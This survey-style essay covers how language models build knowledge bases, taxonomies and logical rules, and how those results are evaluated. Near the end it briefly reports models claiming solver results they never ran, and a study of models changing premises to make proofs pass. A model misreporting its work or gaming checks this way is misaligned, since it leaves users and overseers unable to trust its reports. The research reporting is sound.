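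Hwang and colleagues wanted to include Cyc in their comparison, but Cycorp no longer offered a research licence and a commercial one cost more than $1 million. SUMO's website has the whole ontology for download, along with links from its terms to every word in WordNet. Pease, SUMO's technical editor, has published work on translating it for theorem provers and a 2023 paper on checking GPT's answers against the ontology.

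Open Mind and ATOMIC left meaning informal, so they could use thousands of untrained writers, and nobody had to spend several minutes choosing a microtheory. Their phrases were also close to ordinary text, which made them easy to match with an email and suitable for training a language model. However, a program couldn't work out what followed from them. A theorem prover can show that two rules in SUMO contradict each other, but it can't do this for "birds can fly" and "penguins can't fly" in ConceptNet until somebody decides whether the first link means all birds.

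## Language models that fill in taxonomies

COMET trained a language model to complete triples that people had started. Since 2023, other researchers have used language models to produce the categories themselves and the subclass links between them. This hierarchy, called a taxonomy, is the part of an ontology that Cyc's writers arranged by hand and that Wikidata's editors often get wrong.

### From a prompt to a hierarchy

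*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure behind GPTKB, a knowledge base that consists entirely of a language model's answers. The program starts with one name, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who wrote about linking documents in 1945. It prompts the model for everything about him as triples, at least one of which must name a class he belongs to. A second prompt separates the names in the answers, such as MIT, from dates and other phrases. The program then repeats this for each new name, for ten rounds. The starting name hardly matters, because Alan Turing is two steps from Bush and Kyoto is three.

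This produces plenty of instance-of links but no hierarchy. The model had also used 103,000 different class labels, many of them variants of one another. The program compared the labels' embeddings and merged a label into a more frequent one if the two were similar enough. That left 4,715 classes, which it arranged in four steps:

1. The model writes a short list of very general categories.
2. It scores every class from 1 (most general) to 10 (most specific), so that the program can place general classes first.
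3. For each class, the program starts at the top and asks whether the class is a subclass of one of the branches there. If the model names a branch, the program moves down to it and asks again.
4. When no branch fits, the model rewrites that part of the hierarchy to include the class, and may add classes in between.

A wrong answer near the top puts a class, and everything later placed below it, in the wrong branch. Another method, Chain-of-Layer, guards against this. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the model as building the hierarchy one layer at a time, with a filter that discards any link whose parent isn't among the child's most likely parents.

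*End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes OLLM, a model that writes whole paths instead of answering questions about single links. The researchers made it by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Wikipedia articles and the categories above them. Given an article's title and summary, OLLM writes paths from the most general category down to specific ones. A program combines the paths from all the articles and counts how often each link occurs. It deletes links from a category to itself, and if two categories each appear above the other, it keeps the more frequent direction. Then it drops the rare links.

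### How well the links match a reference

The usual test compares a model's links with those in a hand-built ontology. Precision is the share of the model's links that are in the ontology, and recall is the share of the ontology's links that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

*LLMs4OL* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2023) tested eleven models on assigning types to terms, recognizing subclass links and recognizing other relations. For subclass links, the models had to answer true or false to statements that one type was the superclass of another. Half of the statements had the pair reversed, so guessing would score about 50 out of 100. The best F1 scores were 78 for medical types, 74 for the types that websites use to label their content and 68 for types of place. Flan-T5, a far smaller model than GPT-4, reached 92 on the website types after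 training on examples. GPT-3.5 typed 92 per cent of terms correctly when choosing among four types (noun, verb, adjective and adverb), but the best model managed only around 40 per cent when choosing among 680 types of place.

The same group turned these tasks into a yearly competition. Fourteen teams entered in 2024, and the winners combined language models with older machine learning, rules or search, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025). The 2025 edition added the task of extracting an ontology from text. For 2026 the organizers combined the tasks into three tracks, which *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) lists as Flagship, Reuse and Taxonomy.

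In *When Does Bigger Help?*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026) gave 13 newer models a harder test. They used a search program to find the ten closest entries in an ontology, then asked the models whether a direct subclass link held. Wrong candidates now far outnumbered right ones.

| F1 score for subclass links | Qwen3.5, smallest version | Qwen3.5, largest version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
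| Emotions | 9 | 24 | 42 |
| Biomedical studies | 6 | 22 | 36 |
| Materials science | 8 | 23 | 37 |
| Materials data science | 3 | 8 | 15 |

The smallest model found 62 per cent of the links in the emotion ontology, but only 5 per cent of the links it accepted were right, because it accepted almost everything. GPT-5.5 found 55 per cent, and 34 per cent of the links it accepted were right. Larger models were better mainly at rejecting bad links. Newer models weren't always better, since the three versions of GPT-5.6 mostly scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

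These scores understate the models' ability. The test accepts only direct links, so placing "dog" under "animal" is an error if the reference puts "mammal" in between. And if a model accepts nearly every link it is offered but still misses 38 per cent of the correct ones, the search program probably didn't supply the right parents. *OntoLearner* (2026) reports that having a language model suggest likely parents before the search raised recall from about 33 to 48 per cent with several search models.

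Lo and colleagues found that scores depended as much on the measure as on the model. They compared OLLM's taxonomy with parts of Wikipedia's category system that they had largely kept out of its training. When names had to match exactly, OLLM's F1 score was 9, below the 13 of a program that just repeated the training links. When similar names counted as matches, OLLM scored 92, but the repeating program scored 84, so this measure is too lenient. On a stricter version, which pairs each generated link with at most one real link, OLLM scored 50, the repeating program 31, and a version of Mistral without OLLM's extra training between 46 and 48.

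### Three versions of GPTKB

Hu and colleagues have built GPTKB three times, with a stronger model each time. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the third. For each version, a language model judged a sample of the triples using web search results. It rated triples "plausible" if they were consistent with the search results but not confirmed by them.

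| | 2024 | 2025 (v1.5) | 2026 (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Things described | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 66,523 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Payment for model use | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
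| Plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

The rise from 31 to 75.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4.1's triples were easier to check, but if we leave out the plausible triples, about four fifths of the rest were true in both years.

Version 2.0 does better on this measure too, but its judge also had a short description of each triple's subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the judge accepted only 80 per cent of triples without the descriptions. That figure is the fairer one to compare with the 75.5 per cent for version 1.5, which had no descriptions. People who checked 200 triples from version 2.0 accepted 94.5 per cent.

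The descriptions help distinguish things that share a name. "Munich" is both a city and a 2005 film, and a program that identifies things by name alone mixes up their facts. In version 2.0, each thing has its own identifier. When a new name comes up, the model receives the triple it came from and descriptions of the five most similar entries, then either matches the name to one of them or marks it as new. The eurozone has 21 members. A version that used names alone listed 365, and version 2.0 lists 30.

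Triples also bring back the problem of expressing relations among three things. A triple has no place for the second city in a statement about distance, so GPT-5.1 created a relation, distanceToDresden, to record that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden. A program can't use that relation to find distances from Leipzig. Version 2.0 has 207,633 relations, partly for this reason.

Hu and colleagues present GPTKB as a record of what a model has learned, including its mistakes. A newer tool, *GPTKB Studio* (2026), lets anyone build such a knowledge base on a topic they choose, and comes with a warning that its triples may be false.

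### Loops, duplicates and inventions

Most of GPTKB's triples concern particular things, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its class hierarchy. Hu and colleagues tested the hierarchy separately in 2024, using another language model, which judged 64 per cent of the subclass links correct. If errors were independent, a class four links below the top would have only a 17 per cent chance of a fully correct chain above it. *SPARROW* (2026), a method that builds small taxonomies and merges them, calls this problem "parent displacement", where each link looks plausible locally but the class ends up with the wrong ancestors.

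Loops are the easiest errors for a program to find, since following the links upward leads back to the start. Lo and colleagues found 97 loops in OLLM's Wikipedia taxonomy and removed them all by cutting 26 of its 10,414 links. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) reports counts between 0 and 11, using a program that scans ontologies for common faults. *OntoExtend* (2026) used the same scanner on additions that o1-preview and GPT-5 had made to existing ontologies and found no new serious faults, though adding to a sound hierarchy is easier than building one.

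Cutting a link removes a loop but may not correct the mistake. In Wikidata, "axiom" was under "first principle", "first principle" under "principle", and "principle" under "axiom", as *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024) notes. A program can cut any of the three links, although the better repair may be to merge some of the classes. Peng and colleagues therefore ask a language model about each Wikidata link in both directions:

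| Is A a subclass of B? | Is B a subclass of A? | Verdict on the link from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confirmed |
| Yes | Yes | The classes are equivalent |
| No | Yes | Reversed |
| No | No | Irrelevant |

Near-duplicate classes split the members of one class between two places, though they cause no contradiction. Version 1.5 of GPTKB has about 1.08 million instances of "person" and 139,000 of "human". When Lo and colleagues prompted a model without training it, they got both "Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence" and "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Version 2.0 of GPTKB compares each new class with existing ones, which helps a good deal. In samples that people checked, 94 per cent of the classes it kept apart were really different, but 13 per cent of its mergers were wrong. A wrong merger does more harm than a duplicate because each class gets the other's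 members.

Invented things have become much rarer. The judges could not verify 17 per cent of the things in the first GPTKB, 11 per cent in version 1.5 and 1 per cent in version 2.0 (where they again had descriptions to help them). The early inventions included a series of fictional officers numbered up to "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". A consistency check would not catch them, because the facts about a made-up person can all agree with each other, so someone has to look for evidence outside the knowledge base.

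Wrong facts about real things are now the larger problem. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) collected 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong, usually because the model had named something related instead. Nine had a subject that was invented, ambiguous or very obscure, and nine had a dubious relation.

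Checking the links also can't show what is missing. *TaxoBench* (2026) examined 1,000 taxonomies that models had made for research topics and found that 77.5 per cent lacked a branch that experts considered essential, while 83.4 per cent were badly unbalanced. *BoostTaxo* (2026) shows individual cases in which a model skips a level, adds a needless one, or places a class under what should be its sibling.

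### Instances, parts and topics

GPTKB's procedure separates instances from classes at the start by querying for facts only about names and building the hierarchy only from class labels. This separation depends on recognizing names correctly. On 100 test phrases, GPT-5-nano was right 79 times, the larger GPT-5-mini 96 times and GPT-5.1, the largest, 93 times. OLLM has only one type of link, so its output doesn't distinguish an instance from a subclass.

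A program can flag an item that is both an instance and a subclass of the same class, but it can't detect from a single link whether that link is the wrong type. Flagging every item that has both types of link would be too strict, because an item can correctly be an instance of one class and a subclass of another, as Plumber is in Cyc. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* gives "scientist" as an example of Wikidata's problems because it is an instance of profession and a subclass of person, but this is the same correct pattern.

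Treating parts as kinds also produces wrong links. Lo and colleagues note that some researchers count "is part of" as a taxonomic relation, and they accepted such links from one of the older programs they compared with OLLM. If "wheel" is placed under "bicycle", a program will conclude that every wheel has two wheels. Searching for loops won't catch this error, because a bicycle isn't part of its wheel and so no link runs the other way.

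Topics are even easier to mistake for kinds. Wikipedia's categories group articles by subject, so OLLM's training data put "Sociology of culture" under "Culture", although sociology isn't a kind of culture. A model could therefore reproduce these categories perfectly without producing a taxonomy.

Version 1.5 of GPTKB has the same fault at the top of its hierarchy. GPT-4.1 began the hierarchy with fields such as Science, Engineering, Arts and Humanities, and when Ghosh and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the things below, 60 per cent were under Humanities. The most common class is "person", and since a person is not a field of study, the links near the top can only mean "belongs to the subject of". The list of occupations includes "casino" and "cryptocurrency". Cyc's check on argument types would reject these if somebody had recorded what an occupation is.

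### A link that reads well in English

Suppose a model produces this small taxonomy, in which each class is a subclass of the one it is indented under:

- Animal
  - Pet
    - Cat
    - Dog
      - Sheepdog
      - Feral dog

Every link makes a good English sentence: a pet is an animal, a dog is a pet, a feral dog is a dog. Now somebody adds the rule that pets have owners, and a fact about a dog that lives wild in the hills:

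∀x (Pet(x) → ∃y hasOwner(x, y))

FeralDog(Rex)

The program follows the links from "feral dog" to "dog" and from "dog" to "pet", and concludes that Rex, a feral dog, has an owner. The link from "dog" to "pet" is faulty because it covers every dog, while "a dog is a pet" is only a generic sentence. The repair is to move "dog" directly under "animal" and add a class "pet dog" under both "dog" and "pet". The same repair works for cats.

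None of the checks described so far is sure to find this error. The taxonomy has no loops, duplicates or invented animals. If a program asks about the link in both directions, a model that takes the questions as ordinary English may well answer that dogs are pets and that not all pets are dogs, and the program will then mark the link as confirmed. No contradiction appears until someone records that feral dogs have no owners.

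Guarino and Welty's method, OntoClean, catches the mistake of placing "dog" under "pet". Like "student", "pet" is a role that its members can leave, so it can't be a superclass of a natural kind such as "dog". *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement* (2024) proposes that language models supply the judgements this method needs. Once a class has the right labels, a program can apply OntoClean's constraints. A simpler way to find the same mistake would be to ask a model whether there could be a dog that isn't a pet.

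The large tests count all wrong links together, so they don't show whether stronger models are less likely to place roles above natural kinds or to confuse parts and topics with kinds.

### What an assertion costs

GPTKB 2.0 cost about $1 per 5,500 triples. Liu's estimates for Cyc run from 70 cents to $5 per assertion, so Hu and colleagues could get about 4,000 to 27,000 triples for the price of one Cyc assertion. Their 2024 paper cites an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for other projects that relied on human writers. Although the models became stronger, the number of true triples per dollar fell from about 9,000 in 2024 to about 5,100 in 2026.

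The GPTKB figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the researchers' time, the cost of training, or the work of the people who wrote the training text, some of whom were building ontologies. When Hu and colleagues asked one of Meta's Llama models the same questions, it gave a person's class as Q5, Wikidata's identifier for "human".

The two projects also collected different kinds of knowledge. Under GPTKB's original prompt, the model must return an empty list if the subject is not a named entity, so the program can collect facts about Vienna but not about horses or barns. Cyc's writers concentrated on general rules, each of which can replace a great many triples. The first GPTKB has 318,000 triples about spouses, and only 8,000 of them have a counterpart in the other direction. The rule that marriage is mutual would supply the missing counterparts. Asking the model again is a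 poor substitute. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the counterparts missing from version 1.5, it returned the right one in only 9 per cent of cases.

Cyc's price also includes paying a person to check each assertion and choose its microtheory. Checking each triple in GPTKB 2.0 for one minute would take 640,000 hours, or about 320 person-years. At $30 an hour, each check would cost 50 cents, close to Liu's lower figure for a Cyc assertion. A minute may not be enough, because GPTKB 2.0 records how its program arrived at each triple but gives no outside source for it.

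## Language models that write rules with quantifiers and exceptions

The rule that pets have owners needs an "every", a "some" and a way to allow exceptions, and a triple cannot express any of these. Lenat hoped that language models would write such rules in CycL. An early attempt by GPT-3, which he and Marcus published in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest.

### GPT-3 tries CycL

The task was to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. In ordinary notation, GPT-3's answer comes to this:

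∃x (BlueObject(x) ∧ located(x, Paris) ∧ ∃d (Date(d) ∧ day(d, 25) ∧ month(d, 9) ∧ year(d, 2022) ∧ touched(x, d)))

At first glance this amazed the Cyc team. Then, as Lenat and Marcus report, they saw that the date was touching the object, that "you" was missing, and that several predicates had wrong names or the wrong number and types of arguments. A correct version could treat the touching as an event and name the person who did it:

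∃x ∃e (BlueObject(x) ∧ located(x, Paris) ∧ Touching(e) ∧ performer(e, You) ∧ thingTouched(e, x) ∧ date(e, 25 September 2022))

Cyc's check on argument types could reject a formula in which a date touches things. It would not detect that performer(e, You) was missing from the second formula, because what remains is still a well-formed query about whether anybody touched a blue object in Paris that day. The sentence was also easy because both its quantifiers are ∃, so their order makes no difference. GPT-3 didn't have to make a distinction like the one between the single king all Swedes share and the many mothers they have.

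Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled draft might help, since Cyc could work from the draft and the English together. They proposed that a model translate its training sentences into CycL, starting with small samples. Cyc would repair each translation, put it in a context and check whether Cyc could already prove or disprove it. Cyc would also put its own assertions into English for the model to translate back, and could then check the model's translations against the original CycL.

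The first process would have caught a new rule that contradicted Cyc's assertions, but it would have passed a false rule about something Cyc had no assertions on. The second could have produced millions of marked exercises, though only in Cyc's stilted English and only about things already in its knowledge base.

Lenat and Marcus also wanted to train language models on billions of statements that Cyc would derive and that nobody writes down, for example that people believe cats can breathe.

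Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had already tried a similar division of labour, with statistics in place of a language model. A program found correlations, many of them spurious, between patients' mutations and their diseases, and Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten more steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, a prediction the researchers could check in their database. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc explained a given correlation far faster than it could find plausible chains without one.

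### Axioms from a list of requirements

Researchers have since asked models to write whole ontologies in OWL. They usually give the model a short story about the intended users and a list of competency questions, such as "Who owns this animal?", which the finished ontology must be able to answer. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, the 2025 study that scanned its results for loops and other faults, used 100 such questions from ten ontologies. Its best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did better than novice engineers but still made some common mistakes.

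An ontology can answer its competency questions and still lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a model declares that the domain of the relation hasOwner is Pet. This looks like a check that rejects anything else, as a similar declaration in Cyc would. In OWL it is a rule:

∀x ∀y (hasOwner(x, y) → Pet(x))

If someone then enters a car's owner, the reasoner concludes that the car is a pet. A model might add Car as a second domain to fix this, but OWL joins multiple domains with "and", so everything that has an owner is now both a pet and a car. The query "Who owns this animal?" still returns the right answer.

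The reasoner will report a contradiction only if the ontology also includes the statement that nothing is both a pet and a car. That statement is easy to leave out because it is obvious. Pratt found the same kind of gap in 1994, when Cyc couldn't establish that bread isn't a drink.

Models can also make the mistakes with "some" and "only" that Rector saw in his students. If a model writes "hasOwner only Person" for the rule that pets have owners, a pet without any owner satisfies it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which examines translations into the proof-checking language Lean, includes in its list of possible errors ∃ in place of ∀, an implication that runs the wrong way, and a quantifier with the wrong scope. Scope is the hardest of these to spot:

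(∀x Leaves(x)) → AlarmOn

∀x (Leaves(x) → AlarmOn)

With the first formula, the alarm goes on when everybody has left. With the second, it goes on as soon as one person leaves.

### Whether "birds fly" survives a penguin

A model that writes default rules also has to reason correctly about the exceptions they allow. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested this with seven open models of moderate size. They took generic sentences that the model accepted, such as "Birds fly", added an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again whether the generic sentence was true.

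Agreement fell significantly in every model. In a version with an unnamed property ("Birds have property P"), four models rejected the generic every time they were given an exception. Leidinger and colleagues say the models' behaviour is consistent with human nonmonotonic reasoning. But they also note that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, and that only a classical reasoner would reject it, so their figures seem to me to show the opposite.

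When the property was unnamed, it was somewhat reasonable for the models to agree less with the generic after seeing an exception, because the exception was their only evidence. But agreement also fell when the new example supported the generic. After being told that a kind of bird has property P, Mixtral agreed less than 10 per cent of the time that birds have it. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about cutting grass with hoes, also lowered agreement. Much of the effect may therefore have come from being asked the same question twice, which a model could treat as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

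Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models a wider set of problems, including the Nixon diamond and cases where information about penguins overrides information about birds. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best on the patterns that experts agree about, getting 96.5 per cent right. Models gave similar answers when made-up words replaced the real ones, so they were not just recalling facts about birds.

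Kirkpatrick and Sterken also varied the question to find out whether models confuse "birds fly" with "all birds fly". For the simplest pattern, the averages over all 28 models were:

| Question, given that Tweety is a bird | Right answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| From "birds fly", can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? | Yes | 80.5% |
| From "birds fly", does it follow deductively that Tweety flies? | No | 25.1% |
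| From "all birds fly", does it follow deductively that Tweety flies? | Yes | 74.8% |

In the last two rows, models answered "yes" about three quarters of the time, so adding "all" made almost no difference. They may have treated the generic as a universal statement, ignored the word "deductively", or simply tended to answer "yes".

Results on other patterns suggest that the models weren't simply answering "yes" out of habit. With "all" in the rule, accuracy ranged from 7 to 75 per cent, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken take this as a sign that models treat universal statements inconsistently. But the four lowest scores all come from patterns in which another premise conflicts with the rule. For example, the premises might be that all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety doesn't fly. In ordinary logic it follows that Tweety flies, because everything follows from a contradiction. The models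 nearly always refused to draw that conclusion, as most people would.

The scoring also favours some logics over others. Given the rule "adults have driving licences" and the fact that Mary has none, the correct answer on the benchmark is that Mary isn't an adult. Cyc's defaults allow this backward inference but Reiter's don't, so a model that reasoned exactly as Reiter proposed would lose marks.

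Step-by-step reasoning usually helps language models, but it lowered the scores of the better ones by 11 points on average. In some of the written reasoning, the model treated an exception as proof that the generic statement was false. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason in steps.

Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, asked a subtler question, which is how new information changes the strength of a conclusion. Their program generated about 95,000 problems like this one. Cats sleep in trees, and a wumox is a cat, so wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then gets one more piece of information:

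| New information | Expected effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | Stronger |
| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | Weaker |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | Stronger |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | None |
| Cats sleep in beds | None |

The best of twelve models reached an F1 score of only about 0.64. Models were better at recognizing when evidence supported a conclusion than when it weakened one. But some of the expected answers are debatable. The one about koalas relies on psychological findings that people trust a conclusion more when the evidence for it is varied, and a reader could reasonably answer that koalas are irrelevant. Default logic can't produce these answers. In Reiter's system, the information about cheetahs doesn't change the conclusion, because we know only that a wumox is a cat, and the default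 still applies to it. Cyc gave up numerical certainty, so it also can't record that a conclusion has become a little weaker.

*DERELAB* (2026) again deals with withdrawing conclusions outright. Its problems are conversations in which a new fact can invalidate an earlier chain of reasoning. For example, the new fact might be that block A is an exception to the rule that heavy blocks are on the table.

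More recent models judge generic sentences in much the same way as people do. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, had twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, rate sentences from −3 (reject) to +3 (accept). They compared the results with a formula that an earlier study had fitted to human ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable the sentence is. P, from 0 to 100, is how likely a member of the category is to have the property. C, from −3 to +3, is how strongly the property points to that category rather than to similar ones. If P is 10, increasing C from −1 to 2 raises the predicted rating from about −2.5 to 0.7, so a rare but distinctive property can make a generic acceptable, which is how people come to accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". If P is 90, the same change in C raises the rating only from 1.5 to 2.3.

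The two factors affected the models' judgments in the same direction as people's, though less clearly. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. Unlike people, the models were no more likely to accept a sentence when it described a dangerous property, even though they identified carrying malaria as striking.

A model that judges generics well can still write bad rules, because a true generic such as "ducks lay eggs" can make a poor default. Abassy and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred "all ducks lay eggs" from "ducks lay eggs". People often accept this inference too, so human-written text won't necessarily teach a model to avoid it.

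### Writing the exceptions

Knowledge bases such as ConceptNet rarely list the exceptions to their general statements. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a program to supply them, described in *Penguins Don't Fly*. It combined the small language model GPT-2 with templates from linguistics and produced 6,297 exceptions to about 650 generic sentences. People accepted its first choice of exception 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-3. Both systems were much better at giving examples that fitted a generic sentence than at giving exceptions to it.

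The program produced two kinds of exception. "Penguins can't fly" is an exception to the reading that all birds fly. Guns used for target practice are an exception of the second kind, to the reading that guns are only for hunting. "Stars produce light" is also supposed to be of the second kind, as an exception to the reading that stars produce only radiation, but it fails because light is a form of radiation. A knowledge base has to keep the two kinds apart, because only the first should stop a program from applying the rule.

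A list of exceptions is less useful than a rule that describes them. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) tested whether models could write such rules in logic with McCarthy's predicate Ab, for "abnormal". One of the test's defaults has this form:

∀x (∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Q(x))

The letters have no meaning in the test, but we can read R as "has as a parent", P as "is Swedish" and Q as "speaks Swedish". The default is that anyone with a Swedish parent speaks Swedish. The model receives several small worlds, each with about ten objects, in which some objects break the default. It has to write one definition of Ab that works in all of them. If S(x, z) means that x grew up in a foreign country z, the answer might be ∃z S(x, z), meaning that the exceptions are people who grew up abroad.

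A program called a solver checks each definition exactly. Calling everyone abnormal would always remove the conflicts, so Batzoglou also counted how many more exceptions a definition made than necessary. He then tried the definitions in five new worlds for each problem:

| Model | Works in the worlds shown | Works in the new worlds | Average size of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 15 |
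| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 7 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, mostly failed, while the best models of early 2026 nearly always found a definition that fitted what they had seen. The scoring on new worlds is strict, because a definition that fails on any one of the five counts as a failure. If results on the five worlds were independent, Claude's 62 per cent would correspond to about 91 per cent for a single world.

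GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions but did badly in the new worlds. Its long formulas often picked out the particular objects that had caused problems, much like defining flightless birds as Tweety and Pip. The solver could detect this fault only by testing the formula on new worlds.

Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) encountered the same difficulty in *DeFAb*. Their tasks come from the Gene Ontology, a hand-curated description of what genes do, but they explain the problem with a penguin. A theory predicts that birds fly, and someone sees a penguin that doesn't. The useful exception covers all penguins, because an exception for that one penguin would leave the theory wrong about the next, and an exception for all birds would lose the correct predictions about sparrows.

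Cooper and colleagues tested six models on 336 tasks. In 300 of them, the model had to supply a missing fact or rule. In the other 36, it had to withdraw one wrong prediction and keep all the others, and an exception for a single case could meet both conditions. A simple program with no language model solved all 336 tasks, and so did two of the models. The other four models failed 1,054 times in total, but only 36 of those failures were properly formed answers that were wrong. In the rest, the model broke the rules for answers or ran out of space. Cooper and colleagues are now preparing tasks that also specify which other cases the exception must cover.

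Whoever writes those tasks must already know the right scope. One flightless penguin is equally consistent with an exception for penguins, for Antarctic birds, or for black-and-white birds.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics provides a much harder test of quantifiers, and current models pass it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers,

∀a ∀b ∀c ∀n (n > 2 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

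In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents running on a general-purpose Claude model wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines in Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Many of these rest on others, so a system that regularly confused "every" with "some" could not have finished the proof.

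The agents could work largely without people because Lean checks every step. When a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and the agent tries something else. Lean can't check whether the final theorem is the one people wanted, so a separate program confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. People had written and agreed on that statement beforehand.

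Those two checks also protect the result from mistakes in between. If an agent gave one of its own concepts a misleading name or an odd definition, the final theorem would still be true, because Lean had checked that it follows from the axioms. An everyday knowledge base has no such final theorem. People want to use each of its rules directly, so each one has to be right.

There are no agreed axioms from which "pets have owners" follows. If a model enters the rule that every dog has an owner and the fact that Rex, a feral dog, is a dog, Lean will accept a proof that Rex has an owner. The proof is correct, but the rule is false, and Lean takes the rule as given. To find the error, somebody has to know that feral dogs don't have owners.

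A language model could look for exceptions to the rules. Asked whether every dog has an owner, a current model can easily come up with strays, and it can check thousands of rules this way. But it checks a rule with the same knowledge it used to write it, so it may miss the same exception twice. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. By contrast, the result of a Lean proof check doesn't depend on what the model knows.

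### What a reasoner can catch

Many systems now have a model translate English into logic and leave the deduction to a separate program. In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), the model produces several translations of the same problem. A solver discards the ones that contradict themselves or leave the answer open, and the system combines the answers from the rest. The paper acknowledges that a translation can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. If the model misreads a sentence the same way each time, its translations will agree on the wrong meaning.

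Legal texts are closer to common sense than mathematics is, since they are full of general rules and exceptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models translate legal texts for a solver that decides whether a conclusion follows, is contradicted or remains open. Claude did best, with errors in about a quarter of cases. Most of these errors were mismatched types and some were faulty syntax, both of which a program can detect. Some translations also introduced incorrect assumptions, which are more dangerous because the solver treats them as part of the law.

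Some models reported a result as if it came from the solver when they had never run the code, and the solver's real answer was that the question remained open. This is easy to prevent if the surrounding program runs the solver and reports what it returns. The study also found cases that favour the solver, in which a model reasoning on its own overlooked a condition that the formal version included and the solver took into account.

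A model asked to write both the premises and the proof could also change the premises to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* looked for this under conditions meant to encourage it and found it rare. But an accidental mistranslation undermines the conclusion just as much.

For the rule that pets have owners, some mistakes are much easier for a reasoner to catch than others:

| What the model writes | When a reasoner can catch it |
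|---|---|
| hasOwner with one argument where it needs two | Always |
| One person owns every pet | If other assertions imply that two pets have no owner in common |
| Anything with an owner is a pet | If the knowledge base has an owned thing that it knows is not a pet |
| Every dog has an owner | If the knowledge base has a dog that it knows has no owner |
| Pets have owners, except for cats | Never by looking for contradictions |

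In the last row the exception is too broad, so the program can no longer conclude that a pet cat has an owner. Losing a conclusion doesn't create a contradiction, so people can detect the loss only if they record the expected conclusion beforehand and rerun the question after every change. Cycorp's regression tests worked this way, as does the verifier that Cooper and colleagues built, which rejects an exception if it removes predictions that should stay.

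Such tests can use ordinary cases. For pets, someone might record that the rules should imply an owner for a cat asleep on somebody's sofa but not for Rex. The reasoner can then check every new rule against both cases, but it can't generate a case like Rex by itself.
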